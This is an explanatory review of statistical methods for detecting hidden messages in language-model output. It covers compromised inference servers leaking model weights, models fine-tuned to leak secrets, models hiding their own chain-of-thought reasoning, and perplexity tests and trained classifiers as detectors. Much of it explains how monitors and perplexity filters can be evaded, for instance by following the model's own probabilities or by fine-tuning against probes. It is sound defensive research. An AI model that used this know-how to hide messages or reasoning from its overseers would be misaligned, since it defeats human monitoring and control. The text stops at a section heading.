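# Statistical detection of hidden messages in language-model text

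## Hidden messages in model text and how detection is measured

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that an observer does not notice it. It differs from encryption, which protects a message's content but does not hide its existence. Steganalysis is the practice of testing whether a text, image or file carries a hidden message, even if nobody can read that message.

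Text from a language model is a convenient carrier for hidden messages because, at most points in a sentence, several next words would work about equally well. Two parties who have agreed on a code can hide information in the choice among those words. The hidden information is called the payload, and its size is measured in bits.

Watermarking, in which a provider marks its model's text to show where it came from, is closely related to steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) places the two techniques on one spectrum. A watermark usually carries a single bit, present or absent, while a steganographic scheme sends many.

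### Sender, receiver and monitor

The standard setting has three parties. A sender produces the text, a receiver extracts the hidden message from it, and a monitor examines the same text and decides whether to flag it. Gustavus Simmons described this setting in 1984, using the example of prisoners who plan an escape through messages that a warden reads. In language-model research, the monitor can be a formula, a trained classifier, another language model or a second run of the same model. The cautious assumption is that the monitor has the details of the hiding method and lacks only the secret key.

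Three situations recur in the literature. They differ in who the sender is and what the monitor can access, and a method that works well in one can be useless in another.

When a server is compromised, an attacker controls the machine that runs a company's model. The model itself works as intended, but the attacker changes which tokens (words or pieces of words) the server returns, so that ordinary answers to customers carry hidden data out of the company. This payload may be private prompts or the model's own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, point out that a server has to return tokens to its clients, so the company can monitor and slow this channel but cannot close it. The company has a strong advantage, however, because it owns the model and can run the same prompt again on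 a machine it trusts.

If a model has been trained to leak secrets, the fault is in its weights, and the server runs correctly. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) describes an institution that runs a model on private infrastructure and relies on restricted network access to protect its secrets. Someone has already fine-tuned the model to encode a secret from the prompt, under a key, in a fluent answer. When the institution publishes the answer, an outsider with the key can read the secret. Rerunning the model on a trusted machine only reproduces the leak, so Rinberg and colleagues exclude leaks that are the model's intended behaviour from what their replay scheme can catch.

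Anyone monitoring such a model has to examine its text, find an untampered model to compare it with, or inspect its internals. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* reports that linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, extract secrets up to 33% more readily from the later layers of the fine-tuned models than from their base models. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) then fine-tuned leaking models to evade such probes, with considerable success.

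In the remaining situation, a model hides a message or its own reasoning of its own accord, with no outside attacker. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, separate messages meant for another model from reasoning that a model encodes for its own later use. In the second case, the model is both sender and receiver, and the carrier is its chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer. They reproduce a strangely worded passage from the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 and leave open whether the wording is an attempt at encoding or a harmless quirk. They judge that current models' abilities are still at an early stage, so they plant the codes on purpose in their own experiments.

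The main detection methods line up with these situations as follows.

| Method | Situation it addresses | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity test | Any of the three, provided the hiding leads to improbable words | A model that supplies probabilities |
| Trained classifier | Any of the three, provided the hiding resembles the training examples | Labelled samples of innocent and message-carrying text |
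| Comparison with a reference model | Compromised server; model trained to leak | A trusted model or its outputs |
| Replay with the recorded random seed, on one response or added up over many | Compromised server | A trusted copy of the model and a reliable log of prompts, outputs and seeds |
| Language model as monitor | Chiefly a model hiding of its own accord | A second model to read the text |
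| Test of what the text enables its reader to do | Chiefly a model hiding of its own accord | A task, and a comparable agent that does not know the code |

### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With z for the scores and T for a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

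p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a toy model has four tokens, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution to about 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05. Raising it to 2 flattens the distribution to about 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Many systems also drop unlikely tokens before sampling, for instance by keeping only the 50 most probable.

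The software then draws a token at random. One common method lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch equal to its probability. In the toy case, the first token covers 0 to 0.5, the second covers 0.5 to 0.75, and the others share the rest. The software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.6, it outputs the second token.

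These random numbers come from a deterministic generator that starts from a seed. Anyone with the seed and the same probabilities can work out which token should have appeared. Rinberg and colleagues explain that this occasionally fails even when everyone is honest, because computer arithmetic rounds and the order of additions depends on how busy the hardware is. When the choice between two tokens is close, the tiny differences that result can change which one is selected. Such differences between honest runs are called benign nondeterminism.

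If a monitor has the seed, it can check whether a token is the one the model should have sampled, apart from rounding differences. Otherwise, it can judge only whether the token was plausible.

### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

Three quantities describe how predictable a text is to a model. The first is the surprisal of a token, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The four toy tokens have surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits.

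Perplexity is two to the power of the average surprisal per token. A text made only of the toy model's most likely token has an average surprisal of 1 bit and a perplexity of 2. One made only of the two rarest tokens averages 3 bits, for a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would give the same average surprisal.

Entropy is the surprisal to expect before the draw, with each token weighted by its probability:

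1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits

So a long text sampled normally from the toy model, with no hidden message, has an average surprisal near 1.75 bits and a perplexity near 3.4. The entropy rises with temperature, from about 1.19 bits at 0.5 to about 1.94 bits at 2. At temperature zero the entropy is zero, because the model always picks the most likely token.

Entropy also caps the hidden rate (the number of payload bits per token) of any text that follows the model's probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues derive this cap from Shannon's source coding theorem. If a receiver could always recover more bits from a text than the text's entropy, the text would compress the payload further than the theorem permits. Text from the toy model at temperature 1 can therefore carry at most 1.75 hidden bits per token. Real models often give one token nearly all the probability, for example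 in the middle of a familiar phrase or a line of code, and tokens at those positions can carry almost no hidden information.

A sender who ignores the model's probabilities can exceed the cap. If the sender uses all four toy tokens equally often, each token carries 2 bits, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. But the model would not have written the tokens in those proportions, so a monitor can measure a higher average surprisal under the model, 2.25 bits per token instead of 1.75.

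### Cachin's definition of security

The cryptographer Christian Cachin turned this idea into a definition, which Anwar and colleagues restate. It compares the probability distribution of innocent texts, called the cover distribution, with the distribution of texts that carry messages. A hiding system is ε-secure if the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most ε, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, which happens only when the distributions are identical. KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probabilities under the two distributions, averaged over texts from one of them.

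For the sender who uses the four toy tokens equally often, the divergence is 0.25 bits per token. (The divergence generally depends on which distribution is used to take the average, but here both give 0.25.) If the tokens are independent, their divergences add up, so a 25-token text has a divergence of 6.25 bits and a 100-token text has 25 bits. A sender who goes undetected in one sentence may therefore be detected over a page. When the two distributions are nearly the same, no test on the text alone does much better than guessing.

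The definition measures how far message-carrying text departs from innocent text, and it takes the distribution of innocent text, called the cover distribution, as given. Nobody can write down this distribution for human prose, but a language model comes close to providing it for its own output, since the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole text given the prompt.

How much this helps depends on the situation. The owner of a compromised server has the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, and so can compute the cover distribution, apart from rounding error. The institution with a leaking model would need the model's probabilities from before somebody tampered with it, and may never have had that version. A person who finds the published text without its prompt knows even less and can only approximate the cover distribution.

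Anwar and colleagues consider the need for a sample of innocent reasoning circular when a model hides its own reasoning. Collecting the sample requires already knowing which reasoning is innocent, which is what the monitor is meant to determine. Using a sample from another model does not solve the problem, because normal reasoning differs considerably between models and training methods. In practice, people have instead had another model judge whether a chain of thought looks odd or illegible. This check can miss encoded text that reads normally, and it can flag odd text that is a harmless by-product of training.

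The objection seems right for hidden reasoning, but it does not apply to the compromised server, because the owner can compute the probabilities of innocent text directly. Anwar and colleagues themselves see statistical tests that take little compute as useful for a first screen.

### Thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each item a score, and the monitor flags items that score above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of items without a hidden message that the monitor flags, and the detection rate is the share of items with one that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also lowers the detection rate.

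In the toy model, the monitor computes the average surprisal of each 25-token text and flags any text above 2 bits. If tokens are independent, it flags 5 to 6 per cent of innocent texts and just over 90 per cent of texts from the sender who uses all tokens equally. Raising the threshold to 2.25 bits cuts false positives to 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, but the monitor then catches just under half of the message-carrying texts. Longer texts reduce both kinds of error. With 100 tokens and the original 2-bit threshold, the rates of false positives and missed messages each fall to 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

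Papers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen item with a hidden message scores higher than a randomly chosen item without one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 25-token toy monitor has an AUC of about 0.98, but it misses half the messages when its threshold is set to allow very few false alarms. AUC is therefore useful for ranking detectors but a poor guide to operating one. The fraction of flagged items that actually contain a message also depends on the base rate, which is the fraction of all monitored items that contain one.

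A false-positive rate must also specify whether it is per token, per response, or per stream of many responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replayed 250 innocent responses from each of four models with the recorded seed and counted the differences. For Llama-3.2-3B, only 0.40% of tokens differed, but 41.2% of responses contained at least one differing token. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.55% of tokens and 79.2% of responses. A detector that flags any mismatch would therefore flag between two and four in five innocent responses, even on hardware that reproduces all but about one token in 200.

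Rinberg and colleagues give two different false-positive rates for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while their list of contributions puts it at 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. Their classifier works on single tokens and their longest responses ran to 500 tokens, so the first rate would mean up to five false flags in a long response, and the second about one in every twenty long responses. A security team could perhaps tolerate the second rate, but it could hardly act on flags at the first without some rule for combining them.

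### Converting hidden rates

Papers give the rate of hidden data per word, per kilobyte, per response or per token. Converting between these units requires the average length of a token, which depends on the tokenizer and the language. The conversion factors below assume English prose, with about four bytes per token and three words for every four tokens. These figures are approximate, and those for program code or other languages can differ considerably.

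| Quoted unit | To get bits per token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per word | multiply by 0.75 | 1 bit per word is 0.75 |
| Bits per kilobyte (1,000 bytes) | divide by 250 | 25 bits per kilobyte is 0.1 |
| Bits per response | divide by tokens per response | 3 bits in 500 tokens is 0.006 |
| Nats per token (natural logarithms) | multiply by 1.44 | 1 nat is 1.44 |

Some studies report results as the time needed to steal a model. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, with 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, their scheme lengthens the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and 200 days of that traffic is about 50 trillion tokens at four bytes each, so the estimate corresponds to a hidden rate of at most about 0.16 bits per token.

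The rate also depends on which tokens an author counts. If one response in ten carries 0.1 bits per token and the others carry nothing, the rate is 0.1 within those responses and 0.01 across all traffic. The higher rate helps predict whether a test of a single response will succeed, and the lower rate helps predict how long the theft will take.

### Why a hidden rate needs a detector beside it

The hidden rate alone is a poor measure of how safe a channel is for its user. In the toy example, a simple surprisal test flags more than nine in ten texts from the sender who hides 2 bits per token. A sender who followed the model's own probabilities could hide up to 1.75 bits per token, and the same test would flag those texts exactly as often as texts with no hidden message.

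Measurements on real models show the same dependence. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated an attacker on a compromised server who could not see the random seed and hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token, depending on the model. They ran two detectors on the same traffic, resampled into 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each model. Their own detector, which adds up evidence across responses, flagged every attacked stream, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and no innocent ones. The token classifier of Rinberg and colleagues, set to raise the alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous, missed every attacked stream and flagged every innocent one.

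The comparison is somewhat harsh on the token classifier, because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine token scores, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues supplied the first-token rule. The reversal occurs because the classifier labels a token "dangerous" only if it both disagrees with the seed and ranks low among the model's candidates, and this attacker used only high-ranking tokens. Honest random sampling sometimes picks a low-ranking token, and rounding occasionally makes that pick disagree with the replay.

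The same detector can give different results depending on the model and the machines that serve it. Against a stronger attacker who knew the seed, the accumulating detector caught every stream from Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token. It caught none from Qwen3-30B-A3B at the higher rate of 0.0304, because honest runs of that model already produced more of the mismatches that count as suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues attribute this background noise to the combination of model and serving software, and recalibrate for each deployment.

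## Perplexity tests on generated text

The simplest way to look for a hidden message is to check how predictable the text is. The monitor runs the text through a language model, averages the surprisal of its tokens, and flags the text if the average is outside the usual range for innocent texts. Papers usually report the result as perplexity, which increases with average surprisal, so a test on either flags the same texts.

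The monitor sets the range from a sample of innocent text. If it scores 10,000 innocent responses and places the limits so that five fall below the range and five above, it will flag about one innocent response in 1,000, as long as later traffic resembles the sample. With a target of one in 10,000, only one response in the sample would fall outside the limits, which is too few to place them reliably.

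The innocent sample also has to match the monitored text in length and processing. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, note that models usually give lower probabilities to the first tokens of a text, so short texts have higher perplexity than long ones. Saving a model's output as plain text can also raise its perplexity, because the monitor has to split the text into tokens again and sometimes gets different tokens from those the model produced. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), the substituted tokens generally have lower probabilities. A monitor that is calibrated on the model's original tokens and then tests re-split text will therefore raise extra false alarms.

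### Why both high and low scores matter

Hidden messages can raise or lower a text's average surprisal per token. In the four-token toy model from the previous section, a long innocent text averages about 1.75 bits per token. Senders who use the model differently produce different averages.

| How the sender picks tokens | Hidden bits per token | Average surprisal | Gap from innocent text |
|---|---|---|---|
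| All four equally often | 2 | 2.25 | +0.50 |
| Only the two likeliest, equally often | 1 | 1.50 | −0.25 |
| The two likeliest for two-thirds of tokens, all four for the rest | 1.33 | 1.75 | 0 |
| With the model's own probabilities | up to 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |

An upper limit on perplexity flags text from a sender who uses all four tokens equally. Text built from only the two most likely tokens is more predictable than the model's normal output, so the monitor needs a lower limit as well. Text that mixes the two methods passes both limits, but the second most likely token appears in it 42% of the time instead of 25%. A monitor that counts tokens at each probability level would eventually detect that difference, but it would find no such difference in text that follows the model's own probabilities.

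Text that is too predictable can be a sign of a hidden message, because many hiding methods choose only from a short list of the most likely words, while ordinary sampling sometimes picks a less likely one. But unusually high or low perplexity also has innocent causes. Typing errors, unusual names and strings of digits raise perplexity, while boilerplate, quotations and a low temperature setting reduce it.

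### Comparing surprisal with entropy

A text's average number of bits per token depends on its subject as well as on the sender's choices. Program code might average 0.5 bits and a short story 3 bits, so a range that covers both has to be wide. If a payload raises the code's average from 0.5 bits to 1 bit, it still falls within that range.

The monitor can remove most of this variation by computing the entropy at each position and subtracting it from the surprisal of the token that appeared:

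D = (1/n) Σ (s_t − H_t)

Here s_t is the surprisal of token t, H_t is the entropy at its position and n is the number of tokens. If the tokens were sampled at random from the model's distribution, the difference between s_t and H_t has an expected value of zero at every position, in both code and fiction. The code with the payload now scores 0.5, well away from code without one. The error is also easier to estimate, because the differences in randomly sampled text are uncorrelated, while raw surprisals tend to rise and fall together over a passage. The differences are uncorrelated because each has an expected value of zero whatever came before it.

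Positions where the model is almost certain are especially informative. Norelli and Bronstein use the example of a sentence about the Gallic wars that breaks off after "Gaius Julius". Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%, so any other token has a surprisal of at least 4.3 bits, and ordinary sampling produces one less than once in 20 draws. In their hiding method, the hidden text determines how often the top-ranked token appears, regardless of how certain the model is. For a 1,300-token article from *The Economist*, the top-ranked token appeared about 40% of the time, so text that hides the article would lack the obvious word at most positions where there is one. At open-ended positions, the method picks the top token too often. The two errors partly cancel in any average, including D, so it makes sense to examine low-entropy and high-entropy positions separately.

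This comparison works only if the monitor has the probabilities the server used, which depend on the prompt, the temperature and any rule for dropping unlikely tokens. If the toy model samples at temperature 0.5 and the monitor assumes temperature 1, innocent text appears 0.39 bits per token too predictable. The owner of a compromised server has these probabilities, but someone who finds a text online usually has to use the raw average or an approximation.

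### Early measurements

Tests of this kind are older than large language models. *Applying statistical methods to text steganography* (Nechta and Fionov, 2011) describes a 2008 detector that classified texts using an entropy-like score for their words and the variance of that score. The detector distinguished normal text from the output of Nicetext, an early program for hiding messages in generated text, with over 99% accuracy on texts longer than 400 bytes (roughly 100 tokens) and over 85% accuracy on single sentences.

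A related test used ordinary file compression. The analyst appended the suspect text to a known innocent sample and to a known message-carrying sample, and checked which sample helped the suspect text compress better. In detecting text from a program called Texto, the test was over 99.98% accurate on texts above 400 bytes. Text from such generators was easy to detect, however. Nechta and Fionov describe it as usually meaningless.

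Later studies used perplexity mainly to show how well their own hiding methods worked. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding*, generated 1,000 sentences at each of several hidden rates. In the style of movie reviews, the mean perplexity rose with every step:

| Hidden bits per word | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.5 |
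| 2.0 | 20.4 |
| 2.9 | 35.0 |
| 3.6 | 73.5 |
| 4.0 | 137.1 |

The pattern was the same for news and tweets. An older method that ignored the differences in probability between candidate words stayed near 430 at every rate. The authors read lower perplexity as better concealment, but they give no perplexity for human-written reviews, so it is impossible to tell which of these rates would have looked normal. At 1 bit per word, the sender picks among very few words, and the resulting perplexity of 15.5 might well be suspiciously low.

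Two years later, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Graph-Stega*, found almost no trend in perplexity as the hiding rate rose. Their sentences, in the style of car reviews, had perplexities of 180, 173 and 186 at 1.23, 2.01 and 2.49 bits per word. Normal sentences from the same collection averaged 164.5. The results probably differ because the 2018 method hides information in the choice of each word, so a higher rate forces less likely words, while *Graph-Stega* hides it in the choice of what the sentence is about and then uses the most probable words available to write it.

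In *Graph-Stega*, sentences carrying hidden messages differ in perplexity from normal sentences by only 0.07 to 0.18 bits per word. A trained classifier still reached 72% accuracy at the highest embedding rate, so near-normal perplexity did not make the sentences undetectable.

In *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured the perplexity of 1,000 movie-review sentences without a payload and 1,000 with a payload at each embedding rate, using the model that had generated the payload sentences. They also calculated a position-wise perplexity, which is two to the power of a single word's surprisal. When they averaged this over many sentences at each word position, the averages differed clearly between sentences with and without a payload. They concluded that a threshold on whole-text perplexity would separate most message-carrying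 texts from normal ones, but they gave no error rates.

Another experiment tested whether the monitor needs the sender's model. A network with random weights showed no visible difference between the groups, but a network of the same design trained on 10,000 innocent texts showed a marked difference. This suggests that a monitor with plenty of innocent text may not need access to the sender's system, although the training and test texts came from the same collection of reviews.

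One of their results conflicts with the 2018 interpretation. Their trained classifiers mostly became less accurate as more bits were hidden per word. For one method on movie reviews, accuracy fell from 96.2% at 1 bit per word to 93.2% at 3 bits. If higher perplexity made detection easier, accuracy should have risen. A plausible explanation is that the low-rate sentences were too predictable, and hiding more bits brought the variety of their word choices closer to that of human writing.

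### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work on hiding methods still treats low perplexity as a sign of safety. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025), for example, states that lower perplexity makes a message-carrying text harder to tell from normal text. This is true only until perplexity falls to the level of normal text. Below that level, a monitor that sets a minimum perplexity has more reason to flag the text.

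Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *A Character-based Diffusion Embedding Algorithm for Enhancing the Generation Quality*. They compared several hiding methods at similar rates, between 3.4 and 4.4 bits per word, and found perplexities from 5.5 to 528. A monitor who doesn't know the method can therefore learn little about the size of a payload from perplexity. Within a single method, perplexity followed the older trend and rose with the rate, from 333 to 528 in one case and from 22.7 to 30.6 in another. They scored the texts with BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, so their values are not comparable with perplexities from models that read left to right.

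Discop, one of the low-perplexity methods in that comparison, scored 7.2. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) lists it among the schemes that leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Neither the raw average nor the comparison with entropy can detect these schemes.

A less exact hiding method can still pass a test on short texts. Norelli and Bronstein used Llama 3 8B to compute the probabilities of 1,000 real Reddit posts and comments, each cut to 85 tokens. They chose three of the posts, one of average probability and two near the extremes, and produced 100 message-carrying texts from each. The probabilities of these texts fell within the range of the real posts, while those of random English words and random characters fell outside it.

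The message-carrying texts were still less probable on average than the posts they concealed, and a second model, Phi-3 3.8B, showed the same shift. Someone with both versions could usually identify the original because it was more probable. But a monitor normally sees only one text and has to compare it with Reddit posts in general, whose probabilities vary by far more than this shift. The results also come from only three source posts, which is limited evidence about the method in general.

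A monitor that cannot compute the exact entropy can approximate it with a second model. Shportko (2026) tested this in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, using the Binoculars score, which other researchers developed to recognise machine-written text. The score divides a text's average surprisal under one model by the cross-entropy between that model's predictions and those of a closely related model. Shportko used Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version as the pair. The cross-entropy estimates how surprising the text should be, so a high score means the words were more surprising than their context suggests.

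In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote sentences from *The Three-Body Problem* so that each carried 3 hidden bits. After allowing for decoding errors, the text carried about 39 hidden bits per kilobyte, or 0.16 per token. The mean score over 300 texts of one to six sentences was 1.649, and it fell to 1.338 after a language model paraphrased them.

The difference between these averages is statistically significant, with a paired t-statistic of 5.11, but the score is a weak way to flag individual texts. The score fell in only 63.3% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The standard deviation among the message-carrying texts was 1.23, four times the difference between the means. If the scores followed normal distributions with the reported means and standard deviations, the AUC would be about 0.59. This estimate is only a rough guide because one text scored 14.6, which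 shows that the real distribution is far from normal.

The comparison also lacks a group of texts without hidden messages, because the paraphrased texts still carried part of the message. A decoder read 54.8% of the sentences correctly after paraphrasing, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Shportko reports no scores for the original sentences. Shportko's earlier test on acrostics, where the first letters spell out the message, found a much larger effect of 2.23 standard deviations. That fits the general pattern, since a rule that dictates a text's letters forces more unnatural words than a hint about its imagery does.

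Shportko supports the test with a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a text. Under the theorem, hiding a payload in a text while preserving its meaning must raise the text's complexity by at least the payload's complexity, apart from a small logarithmic term. If this were generally true, every payload would leave a trace that a good enough model could measure.

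The proof establishes less than that, because its assumptions can all hold only if the payload is trivially simple. It assumes that a description of the meaning almost completely determines each version of the text, and that the description can be recovered from the text. The original would then determine the rewritten version, and with it the payload. But the proof also assumes that the payload is independent of the original. In practice, a sender who generates fresh text has no original for comparison. Sampling without a payload involves random choices too, and a payload that replaces them need not make the text any more complex than usual.

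*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* shows that large payloads can fit within the perplexity shift that ordinary fine-tuning causes, which is a further problem for an institution whose model is leaking.

### Perplexity filters on a server's outgoing text

Perplexity tests have also been proposed as a defence against theft of a model's weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a cap on outgoing data could delay a thief considerably, because weights are much larger than most files worth stealing. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggested adding a small language model that scores everything leaving the inference servers. The filter would block or flag high-perplexity text, and it could run after the fact to avoid slowing responses.

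Karvonen argued that such a filter could tolerate many false alarms. If 100 megabytes of flagged text left the data centre each day, moving 2 terabytes of weights in that text would take 20,000 days. With a gigabyte of unfiltered traffic a day, it would take 2,000 days. But these calculations cover only the data that fails or bypasses the filter, and a careful thief would hide the weights in text that passes it.

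A commenter on the post objected that natural language has entropy left over even when it reads well, and that an attacker who controls the sampling can use that entropy to encode any data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues later reached a similar view. They describe perplexity filtering as a first defence that takes little compute, but that a capable attacker can evade by making only word changes that keep the whole text's perplexity low.

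The filter still limits how much hidden data the text can carry per token. Because KL divergence is never negative, the hidden rate cannot exceed the text's average surprisal under any left-to-right scoring model. A filter that passes only text with a perplexity below 16 therefore allows at most 4 bits per token. Without a filter, text drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry up to 16.6 bits per token.

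That is about a fourfold improvement, which is modest for this purpose. At 4 bits per token and about four bytes of text per token, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic takes at least eight days, compared with the 200 or more days that Rinberg and colleagues estimate for their replay scheme.

The commenter recommended compressing the text with the small model and sending only the compressed version. Text that averages 4 bits of surprisal per token compresses to about 4 bits per token, so compression gives the same limit as the filter but is easier to enforce, as a hard cap on bytes. The commenter added that if the data centre controlled the sampling process, it could send only the information that separates the large model's predictions from the small model's.

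In the discussion, Karvonen replied that the filter is suited to cases where an attacker controls some of the machines but not the whole data centre, since a single internet connection is easier to secure than every server behind it. The filter could also run before compression. Karvonen argued that an attacker who had to keep perplexity low would have to hide less data per token, and even less without access to the filter's model, but had no measurements of that trade-off. The reply seems right about where to put a filter, but it does not answer the main objection.

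### How much text a small shift requires

When a payload does change the average surprisal, the monitor can detect even a small change by collecting enough text. The following calculation is illustrative and assumes independent tokens. The number of tokens needed is

n = ((z_α + z_β) × σ / δ)²

where δ is the shift in average surprisal, σ is the standard deviation of surprisal from token to token, and the two z values come from the normal distribution. A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 gives z_α = 3.72, and a detection rate of 90% gives z_β = 1.28. With a shift of 0.1 bit per token and a standard deviation of 2.5 bits, the result is (5.0 × 25)², or about 15,600 tokens.

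Halving the shift to 0.05 bits quadruples the requirement, since the shift enters the formula as a square.

| Shift in bits per token | Tokens needed | Equivalent in 500-token responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 630 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | about 3,900 | 8 |
| 0.1 | about 15,600 | 31 |
| 0.05 | about 62,500 | 125 |

The false-positive rate applies to the whole batch of text, and the figures assume a one-directional test. A test for both high and low averages with the same total false-positive rate needs about 16,700 tokens to detect the 0.1-bit shift. On one 500-token response, the one-directional test would detect that shift only about once in 400 attempts.

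Shifts of this size are realistic. The largest gap in *Graph-Stega*, 0.18 bits per word, is about 0.13 bits per token, at a payload of nearly 1.9 bits per token. So a sender can hide substantial data in each sentence, while the monitor needs thousands of tokens to detect a difference in the average.

Detection can be harder on real text than the formula suggests, because innocent texts on different subjects have different true averages, and longer texts do not remove that difference. At the same error rates, a raw average cannot detect a 0.1-bit shift in a single text of any length if those averages vary with a standard deviation of more than 0.02 bits. For a 0.05-bit shift, the limit is 0.01 bits. A monitor that has the model's actual probabilities can remove the differences between subjects by subtracting the entropy at each position. This can also reduce the token-to-token variation. If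 it halved the variance, detecting the 0.1-bit shift would take about 7,800 tokens instead of 15,600.

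## Classifiers trained to recognise text with hidden messages

A perplexity test reduces a text to one number, whereas a trained classifier can use many clues at once, including word choice, word order, grammar and meaning. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each clue. The monitor does not have to know in advance how a hidden message changes a text, but does need a supply of texts that contain hidden messages.

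### How such a classifier is built

The builder of a classifier starts with a collection of innocent texts, such as movie reviews, and runs a hiding method to produce a similar number of message-carrying texts in the same style. The builder puts most of the texts from both groups into a training set and holds out the rest as a test set. During training, the classifier predicts a label for each text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the average surprisal of the correct labels. The builder then measures the classifier's accuracy on the test set.

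The held-out test shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its examples, but the test texts usually come from the same collection, hiding method and language model as the training texts, so the test does not show whether the classifier will work on text from different ones.

Early classifiers used features that researchers chose by hand, such as how often a text used particular synonyms. From about 2019, small neural networks replaced them. In 2021, Yi and colleagues compared several of these networks, using 10,000 message-carrying sentences for each hiding method and rate. They used 70% of the texts for training and 30% for testing. On movie reviews with 3 hidden bits per word, a simple fully connected network reached 78.2% accuracy. A convolutional network, which examines short runs of words, reached 91.8%, and a recurrent network, which processes words one at a time, reached 90.3%.

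The recurrent network improved to 93.2% when it was first trained to reconstruct sentences without hidden messages. Increasing the number of these training sentences from 6,300 to 18,000 helped only a little, raising its mean accuracy on movie reviews from 94.9% to 95.3%.

These results came from older text generators, and the same designs did much worse against newer ones. The recurrent design scored 90% to 95% on movie reviews in 2021. In a 2024 comparison that used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, it scored about 72% against two of the three hiding methods.

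### Fine-tuned large models

That comparison comes from Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, who replaced the small networks with large language models. They used three collections of human-written sentences (movies, news and tweets) and trained a copy of GPT-2 on each. They then generated message-carrying sentences with three methods:

- Huffman coding, which rounds the model's probabilities coarsely
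- arithmetic coding, which follows the probabilities more closely
- adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG), which sorts words into groups of nearly equal total probability

The dataset for each combination contained 10,000 sentences with hidden messages and 10,000 human-written sentences. Three-fifths of the texts were used for training, one-fifth for validation and one-fifth for testing.

Bai and colleagues used two openly available models as classifiers, Llama-7B and Bloomz-7B1, each with about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned both with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For Llama, this meant training 4.2 million weights, or 0.06% of the total, on a single consumer graphics card. They gave the classifier a sentence and asked whether it was steganographic, and the classifier generated its answer as text.

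Fine-tuned Llama beat every earlier classifier in all nine combinations. The table gives the best earlier classifier's accuracy, then Llama's.

| Hiding method | Movies | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 74.4% → 89.4% | 71.0% → 87.6% | 68.3% → 79.3% |
| Huffman coding | 82.0% → 91.0% | 79.3% → 90.0% | 72.2% → 82.4% |
| ADG | 73.1% → 89.2% | 72.0% → 88.5% | 67.2% → 78.4% |

Llama scored between 49% and 54% without fine-tuning, so the result came from training on labelled examples. The wording of the task also affected performance. Bloomz fell to 50% when the prompt contained no question and the labels were 0 and 1, and both models gave unusable answers when the labels were "stega" and "cover".

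The arithmetic coding and ADG results are the most striking because perplexity barely distinguishes those sentences from human ones. In the movie collection, human sentences had an average perplexity of 254, compared with 262 for arithmetic coding and 256 for ADG. Huffman sentences averaged 119, so a lower limit on perplexity could help detect them. Bai and colleagues attribute Llama's advantage to its ability to assess fluency and "rationality", meaning whether a sentence makes sense. Small classifiers often failed to flag sentences that a human reader would find garbled or absurd.

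### Detecting the payload or the generator

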